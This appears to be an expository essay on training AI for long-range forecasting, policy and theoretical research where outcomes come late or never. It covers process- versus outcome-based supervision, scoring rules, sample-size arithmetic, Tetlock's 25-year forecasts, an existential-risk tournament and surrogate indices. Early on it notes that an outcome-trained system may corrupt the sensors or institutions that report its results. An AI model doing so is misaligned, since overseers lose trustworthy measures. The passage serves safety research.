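# Machine learning for long-term forecasting, policy and theoretical research, where outcomes arrive late or never

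## Supervising outcomes and supervising processes

In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a programmer determines how a program behaves. The procedure compares the program's output with the correct answer, then adjusts the program so that its next output is closer. This works well when the comparison is quick and easy, as in board games or school arithmetic, but badly for forecasts about the 2050s, choices between public policies, or theoretical research, where the correct answer becomes known decades later or never.

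People can supervise a machine learning system in two broad ways. They can train or select it by its final results, which is called outcome-based supervision, or by judgments of the steps that lead to those results, which is called process-based supervision.

In April 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun published *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* for Ought, which was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Their first claim is that tasks without outcome data call for supervising the process, because people can supervise the reasoning even when nobody can supervise the result. They had in mind forecasts over years and decades, such as the long-term consequences of vaccines; policy and governance; institutional planning; and research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. They wrote that gathering outcome data for these tasks is "somewhere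 between expensive and impossible". It is far easier to gather for keeping people engaged with videos, designing toxic molecules, persuading someone in a short conversation, or predicting the next thirty minutes. If AI improves only where data are plentiful, it will become good at persuasion well before it can judge whether a thirty-year plan is wise.

Their second claim is that supervising processes is safer. A system trained on a measure of results has an incentive to raise that measure by any means that work, including corrupting the sensors or institutions that report it. Supervising only the process removes this incentive because the training doesn't use an outcome measure.

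### How a model learns from a label or a reward

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In supervised learning, someone supplies an input and a label, the right output for that input. The training program runs the input through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with the next example.

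For a language model, the label is a piece of text, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive word of that text. The people who prepare the text choose what it includes. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that the same method is outcome-based if the target is only the final answer and process-based if the target is the whole worked solution.

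Often nobody can write down the right output in advance, but a person or a program can score an output once it exists. In reinforcement learning, this score is called the reward. The model makes many attempts, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. In one procedure that Uesato and colleagues ran, the model wrote 96 solutions to each arithmetic problem, a program discarded those with a wrong final answer, and the model then trained on the rest as if they were labels. The program checked only the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes still counted as a success if it reached the right number.

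Assigning a label or a reward requires a correct answer to compare against. Arithmetic problems have known answers, but there is not yet one for whether a country will default on its debt by 2055.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast such as 0.7 is neither right nor wrong, but a scoring rule can grade it by turning the probability and the eventual outcome into a number. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

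The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p and states q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the forecaster's report, and the second is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 expects to score 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected score to 0.25, and reporting certainty raises it to 0.30.

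Some plausible rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, without the square, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting honestly and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so a model trained on that rule would learn to overstate its confidence.

A proper scoring rule is therefore a sound training signal for a forecasting model, but only once the question resolves, meaning its answer becomes known. The score also doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind a forecast. If the event happens, a guess of 0.9 made on a whim scores 0.01 and beats a careful estimate of 0.7. Over hundreds of resolved questions, luck mostly averages out and the better forecaster gets the better score. Luck can't average out over a single question about the middle of the century, so anyone who wants to distinguish a whim from a careful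 estimate has to read the reasoning.

### From outcome-based to process-based

Ought described a spectrum from supervising outcomes to supervising processes, using question answering as one example. At the outcome end, developers train a single neural network to map questions to answers, and any document search inside it is trained for the same purpose. At the process end, they train several networks separately. One turns the question into web searches, another selects relevant extracts from the results, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Each learns from human demonstrations of its own task or from feedback on it. A system in the middle keeps the separate components but lets the search component learn whatever queries lead to highly rated final answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun gave WebGPT, an OpenAI model that browsed the web, as an example of this middle type.

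Having separate parts does not by itself put a system at the process end. MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, consists of three networks. One of them looks very much like a model of the world, since it takes a state of the game and a move and gives the next state. But training tunes all three together to maximise expected reward, so that network only has to represent the game in a way that is useful to the other two, whether or not a person could read it.

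Stuhlmüller and Byun illustrated process supervision by sketching a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The reader first settles what the question is (which supplement, what benefit), then searches for studies. For each study, the reader asks whether the participants were similar enough, whether it was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of such trials, and whether the risk of bias is tolerable. The reader discards studies that fail and combines the rest into an answer. If none remain, the reader broadens the question and searches again. They called this "far from a great process", but it has the feature they wanted, which is that someone can check each step the same afternoon without waiting to see the supplement's effects.

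This is a decomposition: it divides a task into smaller tasks that each make sense and can be checked on their own. Ought regarded finding decompositions for long-horizon tasks as the fundamental problem, because people can give demonstrations and feedback on short tasks in a way they cannot on long ones.

They also pointed out that people already trust some results because they trust the process behind them. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Archaeologists date the first stone tools from the sediment around them, whose iron-bearing minerals preserve a record of the earth's magnetic polarity. Both examples still depend indirectly on outcomes, since engineers tested the telescope's parts on the ground and geologists checked the polarity record against other dating methods. Process supervision seems to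 shift the need for outcomes from the whole task to its steps, so how much it helps with a thirty-year forecast depends on whether anyone has been able to test the kinds of steps it involves.

Ought conceded in the post that developers can almost always do better on any single metric by training the whole system end to end, and that computer vision and language processing had both dropped their structured systems for that reason. This advantage matters less where there is no metric to train on, but it matters again once someone substitutes a measurable proxy, such as user ratings, for the missing outcome. A reader commenting on the post doubted that complicated modular systems are easier to debug than a network with one known objective. On that view, people might do more good by using their limited attention to specify the outcome better.

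Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process feedback mostly where it does not. But they note that process feedback can be harder to provide. A computer can improve a chip layout by measuring power consumption and area, whereas judging the steps of a chip design takes detailed expert knowledge. For theoretical research or long-range policy, it isn't obvious that anyone reliably knows what a good step looks like.

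### Three things called process supervision

Researchers use "process supervision" for at least three different practices, and a result about one may be weak evidence about the others.

**(a) Checked decomposition.** In Ought's sense of process supervision, a person designs the decomposition, language models carry out the steps, and someone checks them. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought applied this method to questions about scientific papers. The developer acted as supervisor, looking through the intermediate outputs for the step that had failed and reworking that part of the program. This doesn't require changing the model's weights.

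They also noted that when a model writes out a chain of thought (reasoning text that comes before its answer), nobody can verify that the answer depended on it. If the developer instead passes the reasoning to a second call of the model, and that call has nothing else it could use to solve the task, the answer must have depended on the reasoning.

**(b) Rewards for single reasoning steps.** Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the term for training a model with feedback on each step of its reasoning. The model wrote its own solutions, with no decomposition designed in advance, and human annotators marked the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect. A second model learned to predict these labels, and its predictions served as rewards. Uesato and colleagues add that the idea applies to any sequence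 of actions, as long as the feedback is about each action and doesn't wait for the final result.

Step rewards sometimes depend on outcomes. The annotators could see the reference solution while they marked. A person judging a step may also rely on how similar steps have turned out before, and some automatic methods label a step by what follows from it. Such automatic labels are no use for a question that has not resolved.

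**(c) Approval before consequences.** An overseer rates a proposed action before anyone has seen its consequences, and training uses that rating instead of the consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this into a training method at Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky had earlier called much the same idea process-based supervision and cited Stuhlmüller and Byun for it. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reports that it took him a 7,000-word comment thread to work out that Karnofsky meant something different from what Stuhlmüller and Byun meant.

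Byrnes gives the example of an AI system that thinks for five hours, unobserved by humans, and then proposes to send a certain email. Under Karnofsky's definition, this still counts as process-based supervision, provided the system had no internet access or human contact during those hours. Under Ought's definition, it looks like a failure, since the point of Ought's decompositions is to keep such stretches of hidden computation small.

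Byrnes at first objected that every step a model prints is itself the outcome of a black box, so calling the arrangement process-based is "almost a shell game". I think this is a valid objection to the view that approval reveals how a model reasons.

 It does less damage to the narrower aim of approval, which is to keep real-world consequences out of the training signal.

Step rewards and approval are easy to confuse because both score each step. In ordinary reinforcement learning, however, training adjusts an early step based on all the rewards that follow it, even when every step has its own reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove the influence of later rewards and also prevent the overseer's rating from depending on observed results. The distinction between step rewards and approval is still blurry. One of the procedures in Uesato and colleagues treated each step as a separate episode and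 kept the candidate with the highest score, which comes close to approval. Ought described a process-based business adviser as a system that imitates actions a human supervisor considers good before seeing their results.

The overlap comes partly from shared sources. Stuhlmüller and Byun said that their post contained "almost no new ideas" and credited any there were primarily to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had proposed "approval-directed agents", which choose the action an overseer would rate most highly. Farquhar and colleagues trace the proposal to 2014 and describe its target as similar to their own. According to Byrnes, Karnofsky also got the idea mainly from Christiano. Uesato led the DeepMind study of arithmetic problems and, before that, work in 2020 on algorithms that stop feedback from depending directly on outcomes.

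Reppert and colleagues also distinguish kinds of process supervision by whether the supervisor knows the correct answer. A supervisor who doesn't know it can judge the steps only by their logic and consistency. In their experiments they always had the answer, as did the DeepMind annotators, but a supervisor of thirty-year forecasts would not have it.

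## Why long-range forecasts yield too few outcomes to learn from

Training or selecting a forecaster by outcomes takes many outcomes, because the score on any one question is mostly luck. Long-range questions provide few because they take decades to resolve, many of them depend on the same handful of events, and some of the most important concern things that have never happened. Developers will also have replaced today's models long before these questions resolve.

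### How many questions it takes to tell two forecasters apart

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is better than the other by 0.01 in mean Brier score. On a single question, the difference between their scores may be much larger and may go either way, so suppose this paired difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. Both numbers are illustrative. Over n independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√n. People commonly treat a gap of two standard errors as more than luck. For a gap of 0.01 to reach that threshold, n must satisfy

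0.01 = 2 × 0.1/√n, which gives n = (2 × 0.1/0.01)² = 400.

In general, the number of questions needed is (2/d)², where d, the effect size, is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the paired difference. Here d is 0.1, so 400 questions are needed. If d were 0.4, 25 would be enough.

Four hundred questions are too few to detect the difference reliably. When the true gap is exactly two standard errors, the measured gap falls below that threshold about half the time. Detecting the difference four times out of five would take nearly 800 questions.

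The tester has to wait for all 400 questions to resolve, whether that takes a month or 25 years, and adding more questions doesn't shorten the wait. The delay is a bigger problem for training, which takes many rounds of scoring and adjustment. In 25 years, a model can go through 300 rounds with one-month questions but only one with 25-year questions.

### Questions that share a cause

The 400 questions also have to be independent. Four questions about whether Russia's borders with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Belarus will change within 25 years are not independent, because a forecaster who misjudges Russia's future will probably get several of them wrong. Their answers therefore contain less information than the answers to four unrelated questions.

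If the score differences have an average correlation of ρ between pairs of questions, then n questions carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, 400 questions carry about as much information as 19 independent ones, and adding more questions could never raise that number above 20.

Questions asked on the same day about the next 25 years all depend on the events of the same period, so a world war or an unusually long peace would affect many of the answers at once. Short-range questions can share causes too, but a tester can ask a new batch every month, and the surprises of one month partly average out against those of the next.

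### Events that almost never happen

Many long-range questions ask about the total risk of a rare event over a long period. If the event has probability f in each period, independently of the others, its probability of happening at least once in T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war to illustrate how yearly risks compound in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. A risk of 1% a year comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%, over a century. People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, and those who average them get 1%. The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year, which may be false for wars.

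The same formula shows how little people learn from a quiet period. The chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is 78% if the risk is 1% a year, and 98% if it is 0.1%. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, yet 25 years without a nuclear war is only about 1.25 times as likely under the lower one. Even at 5% a year, the chance of no war is 28%. Tetlock and colleagues argue that nobody can know whether the annual risk from 1997 to 2022 was 5% and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

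Scoring forecasts of many different rare events would help, but it takes a great many events. Suppose each event really has a 1% chance, one forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 0.1%. The expected gap between their Brier scores is (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Detecting that gap by the two-standard-error test would take about 2,000 independent questions, with the event happening in about 20 of them. A logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to whatever happened, penalizes a confident miss much more heavily and reduces the number of questions to about 1,100. These figures are also illustrative, but there are nowhere near 1,100 independent global catastrophes to observe, and after human extinction there would be nobody to record the outcome.

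### Models retired before their forecasts resolve

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for AI forecasters that generates questions automatically and scores the forecasts as the questions resolve. This works well when questions resolve in weeks, because people are still using the system when its scores arrive. A model that answers a 25-year question in 2026 won't be scored until 2051. AI companies release new models at least once a year, so by then the score will describe a system that nobody has used for decades.

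Developers could still put the old question to a newer model and train it on the late outcome, as long as the model didn't already know what happened. But the 2026 model's score would be weak evidence about a 2051 model with a different design and training data. This problem is milder for human forecasters, because someone who made a forecast in 1997 could still be working in 2022 and learn from how it turned out.

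### Old forecasts are hard to score

People published many predictions about the year 2000 in the 1960s and 1970s, and these can be scored without waiting. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting* describes an attempt to do this. Its publisher, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wanted to know how far to trust forecasts at least ten years ahead. The main finding was that it is hard to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises.

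Many forecasters were too vague. In 1964, a group predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether and when the internet fulfilled this prediction depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score.

Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check if the data are missing. One forecast from 1967 was that about 232 million people aged 14 and over would live in the United States by 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over, so they had to guess.

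Most old forecasts also lack a probability, so nobody can tell whether the forecaster's record was good. Someone whose predictions came true half the time has a good record if they gave each one a 50% chance, but a poor record if they gave each one 90%.

A high success rate can also come from easy questions, such as whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years. A researcher could gauge how hard the questions were by comparing the forecasts with a simple trend line or a poll of educated people taken at the time, but such comparisons are often unavailable. Many organisers had no concrete plan to check the forecasts, so forecasters had little reason to try hard. Very few designed their studies to show which methods made forecasts more accurate, which someone would need to know to teach a machine to forecast.

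These problems affect the statistics people quote. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers in which 38–39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those 11 or more years ahead. But each forecast named the year in which a technology would arrive, and naming the right year is harder for more distant dates, even for someone who is right about the technology.

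Accuracy also varies widely by subject. Kott and Perconti cite Albright's check of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field.

Open Philanthropy thought all three studies shared many of the limitations it had listed. It paid Fye's group for a follow-up with a target of at least 400 long-range forecasts, but found the follow-up difficult to learn from too.

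### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, scored in 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided several of these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions and then waiting. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each country on a list was, within 5, 10 and 25 years, to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he asked 34 people similar questions, and added 40 about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. He and his co-authors scored the forecasts in 2022 and published the results in 2024.

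The researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They wanted questions that were easier than naming the US president 25 years ahead, which nobody could reasonably expect to do, but harder than whether Pakistan or Iceland was likelier to build a nuclear bomb, which took no expertise to answer.

The forecasters classified themselves as specialists or not. In 1997, for instance, specialists were people who said they had written articles or other analyses on the topic. The table gives mean Brier scores. The base-rate rule assigns every question the same probability, the frequency with which change occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance, so the rule is hard to beat.

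| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists did better on nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 0.72 to the changes that happened and 0.09 to those that didn't, while the others gave 0.52 and 0.13. The specialists didn't get these results simply by predicting change more often. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentaries on the study, adds that false positives built up more slowly for specialists across the probability scale.

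Specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), one of the commentaries, suggests that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed outsider will miss something important. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue that scientists understand what it takes to build a nuclear bomb much better than anyone understands what causes borders to change.

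Accuracy fell with the horizon in both areas, and the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Part of this increase came from the questions becoming harder, since more changes had happened by 25 years and the base-rate rule did worse too. On borders, forecasters had about a third less error than that rule at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth less at 25. Nuclear specialists still had about half the rule's error at 25 years. These comparisons are rough because they use rounded scores.

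The effect size for nuclear expertise was 0.40, over 126 paired comparisons. By the earlier formula, 25 independent questions would be enough to detect an effect that large. The effect size for border expertise was 0.08. Detecting it would take about 625 independent questions, and the study had 120 paired comparisons, so it can't rule out a small advantage for border specialists.

The 126 comparisons are far from independent, though. They come from 42 questions counted at three horizons, and most of the countries appear in both the 1988 and 1997 lists. Only ten comparisons came out positive, and all ten trace back to India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and North Korea's in 2006. The evidence for specialist skill at spotting new nuclear powers therefore rests on three countries, even after a wait of up to 34 years.

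Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. Few people had expected to find any skill at 25 years, so the questions were an afterthought within a larger project. The samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. Forecasters judged about one country a minute on a probability scale with steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a risk was 0.03 had to answer 0 or 0.1. Zero made up 65% of answers. Tetlock and colleagues also say that their questions were easy and covered a calm period of history.

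A related set of forecasts shows how much scores can depend on one event. In 1997, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 0.05 to a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years and 0.11 within 25, while the others gave 0.13 and 0.18. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, with a mean Brier score of 0.01 against 0.06. Had there been one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with 0.85 against 0.73.

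### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-range questions. The institute asked 172 questions with horizons from a few years to the end of the century, and by mid-2025 it had outcomes for 38. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the scores.

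Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend rule.

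The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly, which helped the simple rules. The length of the forecast probably matters too. In Tetlock's study, the no-change rule matched the nuclear specialists at five years, with a Brier score of 0.02, but did much worse at 25 years, scoring 0.12 against their 0.05. It is hard to show skill over three years if little changes in that time, and a 25-year test gives no results until the 25 years are over.

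The tournament also shows how forecasts on several questions can fail from a shared cause. On four questions about AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One outcome was that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. These count as four resolved questions, but all four forecasts failed largely because language models improved faster than people expected. On the climate questions, forecasters expected too much progress. Experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

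The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result does show that ranking the participants by accuracy has so far favoured neither the worried nor the unworried side. It weakens track record as a reason to prefer superforecasters' long-range estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, preferred their estimates of biological catastrophe to specialists' partly on the basis of what it called "scant evidence" about track records.

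The institute correlated people's accuracy in 2025 with their opinions about 2100. It couldn't use their accuracy about 2100, because nobody knows yet what will happen by then. The result therefore leaves open whether short-range skill helps over long horizons.

The test also had limited power to detect a link between ability and opinion. With 169 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Each person's accuracy score came from at most 38 questions, several of them related, so the scores depended heavily on luck, which makes a measured correlation smaller than the true one. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. The participants were also mostly capable forecasters, and a narrow range of ability makes any link harder to detect.

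Discussion didn't settle the disagreement either. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), participants had incentives to share their best arguments for four months, but neither experts nor superforecasters substantially changed the other group's views. The people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and who do so more freely when an outcome is less likely to embarrass them. If so, the lack of outcomes may affect the forecasts themselves as well as the scoring, which would matter to anyone training a model to imitate experts' long-range forecasts.

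### Whether long-range forecasting is possible

Tetlock and colleagues call the two sides of this debate radical sceptics and moderate meliorists. Radical sceptics think long-range forecasting is futile because small differences in starting conditions can change the course of history, and nobody can measure those differences well enough to predict how. They think any apparent long-range skill is probably luck. Moderate meliorists agree that prediction usually gets harder further into the future, but expect some topics to stay predictable for a long time.

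Sceptics in international relations often draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in his 1997 book *System Effects* that the parts of international politics are so interconnected that a change in one changes others, often late and in unintended ways. The consultants behind the newsletter Predictions used his argument in 2023 to criticise the persuasion tournament. They pointed out that forecasters usually begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and that unprecedented catastrophes don't have one. A forecast decades ahead also depends on many more intermediate events than a forecast for next month. They thought the tournament's long-range forecasts "read more like opinion polls", useful as background for short-range forecasts but not as predictions.

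This seems right for the tournament's forecasts for 2100, since nobody can check them yet, but it doesn't follow that they are inaccurate. Tetlock and two co-authors had replied to Jervis that interconnected systems can still contain pockets of predictability, and that researchers should look for questions of middling difficulty, where a sensible forecaster would give a probability between 10% and 90%. Many existential risks fall well outside that range. In a discussion thread titled *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a former prediction-market trader thought the general question had no answer because feasibility depends on the subject. The trader's examples were that the sun will almost certainly exist in ten years and that nobody can say how a coin will land.

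Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events, and his co-authors accused the superforecasting programme of claiming to assess extreme risks through "sports-like tournaments". In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) deny that this was the aim and see no conflict between improving probability estimates and raising awareness of systemic risk. The 25-year study partly supports Taleb's worry, because a single nuclear war would have reversed the ranking of its forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues accept this and recommend logarithmic scoring where missing a catastrophe is the main concern.

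The meliorists' strongest evidence is the nuclear forecasts. Tetlock had earlier written that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". The 25-year study is evidence of a limited exception. Specialists still beat the others under three definitions of a hard case: only the three countries that did go nuclear, those three plus Iran, and those four plus Iraq, Syria and Libya. Their success therefore wasn't due only to easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. Sceptics can still argue that proliferation was one lucky topic in one period, and the border results are consistent with that.

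According to the paper, its data probably can't settle the matter, because sceptics can call any success a fluke and meliorists can blame any failure on hurried forecasters or immature science. The paper proposes that the two sides design a study together and commit to predictions beforehand. Sceptics might predict that expertise has an effect size of zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and meliorists might predict 0.20, give or take 0.15. An effect of 0.40, like the one for nuclear weapons, would then count heavily against the sceptics' prediction and only slightly against the meliorists'. But the two sides would have to wait years for the outcomes of any new study with long horizons.

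Even if the meliorists are completely right that there is long-range forecasting skill to learn, machine learning would still lack the outcomes needed to train it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, therefore put more hope in forecasters who look a short way ahead and update quickly, so that policymakers can make small adjustments in time. They also propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgments, which produces scores within days.

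We don't know how well forecasters' short-range records predict the accuracy of their longer forecasts. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) listed as an open problem whether near-term progress can be used to validate longer forecasts before they resolve. The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use them to test whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over five to eight.

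## Why policy and theoretical work often yield no outcome at all

Much policy and theoretical work has no date on which it will prove right or wrong, unlike a forecast of the borders of 2050. The effect of a policy depends partly on what would have happened without it, which nobody observes, and many theoretical claims don't predict any event that could settle them.

### The missing counterfactual

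Suppose a city bans cars from its centre, and over the next five years its hospital admissions for asthma fall from 1,000 a year to 900. If admissions would have stayed at 1,000 without the ban, the ban prevented 100 a year. But if cleaner engines would have brought them down to 850 anyway, the ban added 50 a year, perhaps by pushing traffic into residential streets.

Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome with a policy and Y(0) for the outcome without it. The effect of the policy is

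effect = Y(1) − Y(0).

The city observes Y(1) if it passes the ban and Y(0) if it doesn't, but never both. The unobserved outcome is the counterfactual.

Waiting doesn't fix this, because after thirty years the city will have thirty years of admissions data with the ban and still none without it. The counterfactual also becomes harder to guess, since a city without the ban could have changed in other ways over those thirty years. A forecast that admissions will fall to 900 resolves on schedule and can train a forecasting model, but a claim that the ban will prevent 100 admissions a year never resolves. A forecast about a policy the city rejected never resolves either, so a model that advises governments would get outcome data only on the options they chose.

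Comparing asthma admissions before and after the car ban mixes the ban's effect with the effects of everything else that changed over the same period. Comparing the city with others can be misleading because of confounding, where something affects both who adopts a policy and how things turn out. If the most polluted cities are the most likely to ban cars, then cities with bans may have more asthma than cities without them even if every ban reduced it, and a model trained on those records could wrongly learn that banning cars causes asthma.

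### Good results from bad decisions

Even when everyone agrees on what a decision caused, the result may be a poor label for the decision's quality. Suppose an official can save £10 million by cancelling a safety inspection, at a 5% risk of an accident that costs £1 billion. The expected loss is £50 million, so cancelling is a bad decision. But 95% of the time there is no accident, and the official appears to have saved £10 million. If twenty officials independently make the same choice, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them has an accident, and in that case a system trained on their results would learn to cancel inspections.

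Ought described a business adviser that would learn from returns and so favour actions that look good in hindsight. A company that makes thousands of trades can average out much of the luck in its returns, but a government that reforms its pension system once in a generation can't. An overseer could instead rate each decision before its results are known. This keeps luck out of the rating but makes it depend on the overseer's judgment.

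### Randomised trials and natural experiments

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the policy. Researchers still can't observe both outcomes for any one person, but the lottery makes the two groups alike on average, so the group without the policy shows roughly what would have happened to the other group. They can then estimate the average effect:

average effect = average outcome with the policy − average outcome without it.

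This gives a model something to learn from, as long as the lottery includes enough people, schools or towns to keep chance differences between the groups small.

In a natural experiment, an event or an arbitrary rule, rather than a lottery, determines who gets a programme. If students who score 60 on a test get a scholarship and those who score 59 don't, the two groups are nearly alike, and a researcher can compare their later earnings. The result may not hold for students who scored 90, and it will be wrong if some other programme has the same cut-off.

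Both methods estimate the counterfactual but don't shorten the delay. A trial of whether preschool raises earnings at age 40 takes more than 35 years.

### The surrogate index

Researchers can shorten the wait with a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for a late one. For example, they might use children's test scores at seven in place of their earnings at 40. Companies also use surrogates when they test changes to their products. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on industry experience with such tests, defines a short-run effect as the effect after seven days or the length of a typical experiment. In the simplest method it describes, a company measures a change's short-run effect on some metric, sometimes scales it up or down, and uses the result as its long-run estimate.

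The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang developed the surrogate index, which combines many early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the method, which uses two datasets. The first comes from a recent experiment and includes who got the treatment, each person's characteristics X and the early measurements S, but not yet the late outcome Y. The second comes from older records and includes X, S and Y.

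The researchers first use the older records to learn how the late outcome depends on the early measurements:

μ(s, x) = the average of Y among people with S = s and X = x.

This function is the surrogate index, and any machine learning method that predicts numbers can estimate it. They then apply it to everyone in the experiment, which gives each person a predicted late outcome. If a lottery assigned the treatment, the estimated effect is

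average of μ(S, X) with the treatment − average of μ(S, X) without it.

Job training, which Athey and colleagues used as their own example, shows how this works. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a government wants to know how a course affects employment over nine years, but has only 18 months of results. In its older records, people who had a job after 18 months went on to work 70% of the nine years, and people who didn't worked 30%. In the experiment, 50% of the trained group had a job after 18 months, compared with 40% of the untrained group. The predictions are

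trained: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

untrained: 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%.

The government therefore estimates, seven and a half years early, that the course raises employment over nine years by 4 percentage points.

The key assumption is surrogacy, which the statistician Prentice proposed in 1989. It requires that once researchers know the early measurements and people's characteristics, knowing who got the treatment doesn't help them predict the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains the two ways this assumption can fail.

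The treatment may affect the late outcome by a route that the early measurements miss. Suppose the course also gives people a certificate that helps them keep their jobs in a recession five years later, adding 3 points to employment over the nine years. The true effect is then 7 points, but the estimate is still 4. Combining many early measurements makes it more likely that they capture every route.

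A third factor may also affect both the early measurements and the late outcome. People with a job after 18 months may be healthier than people without one, and their health would have helped them find work later anyway. If having the early job accounts for only 10 of the 40 points between the two groups in the older records, the true effect of the course is 0.1 × 10, or 1 point, and the index overstates it fourfold. A lottery for places on the course doesn't remove this error, because no lottery decided who in the older records found a job.

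Confounding can even give the estimate the wrong sign. Heavier early users of a website usually stay longer, but a change to the site might increase early use and still reduce how many people stay. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The method also assumes that the early measurements predict the late outcome equally well in both data sets. A data set with nine years of employment records began at least nine years ago, and the job market may have changed since.

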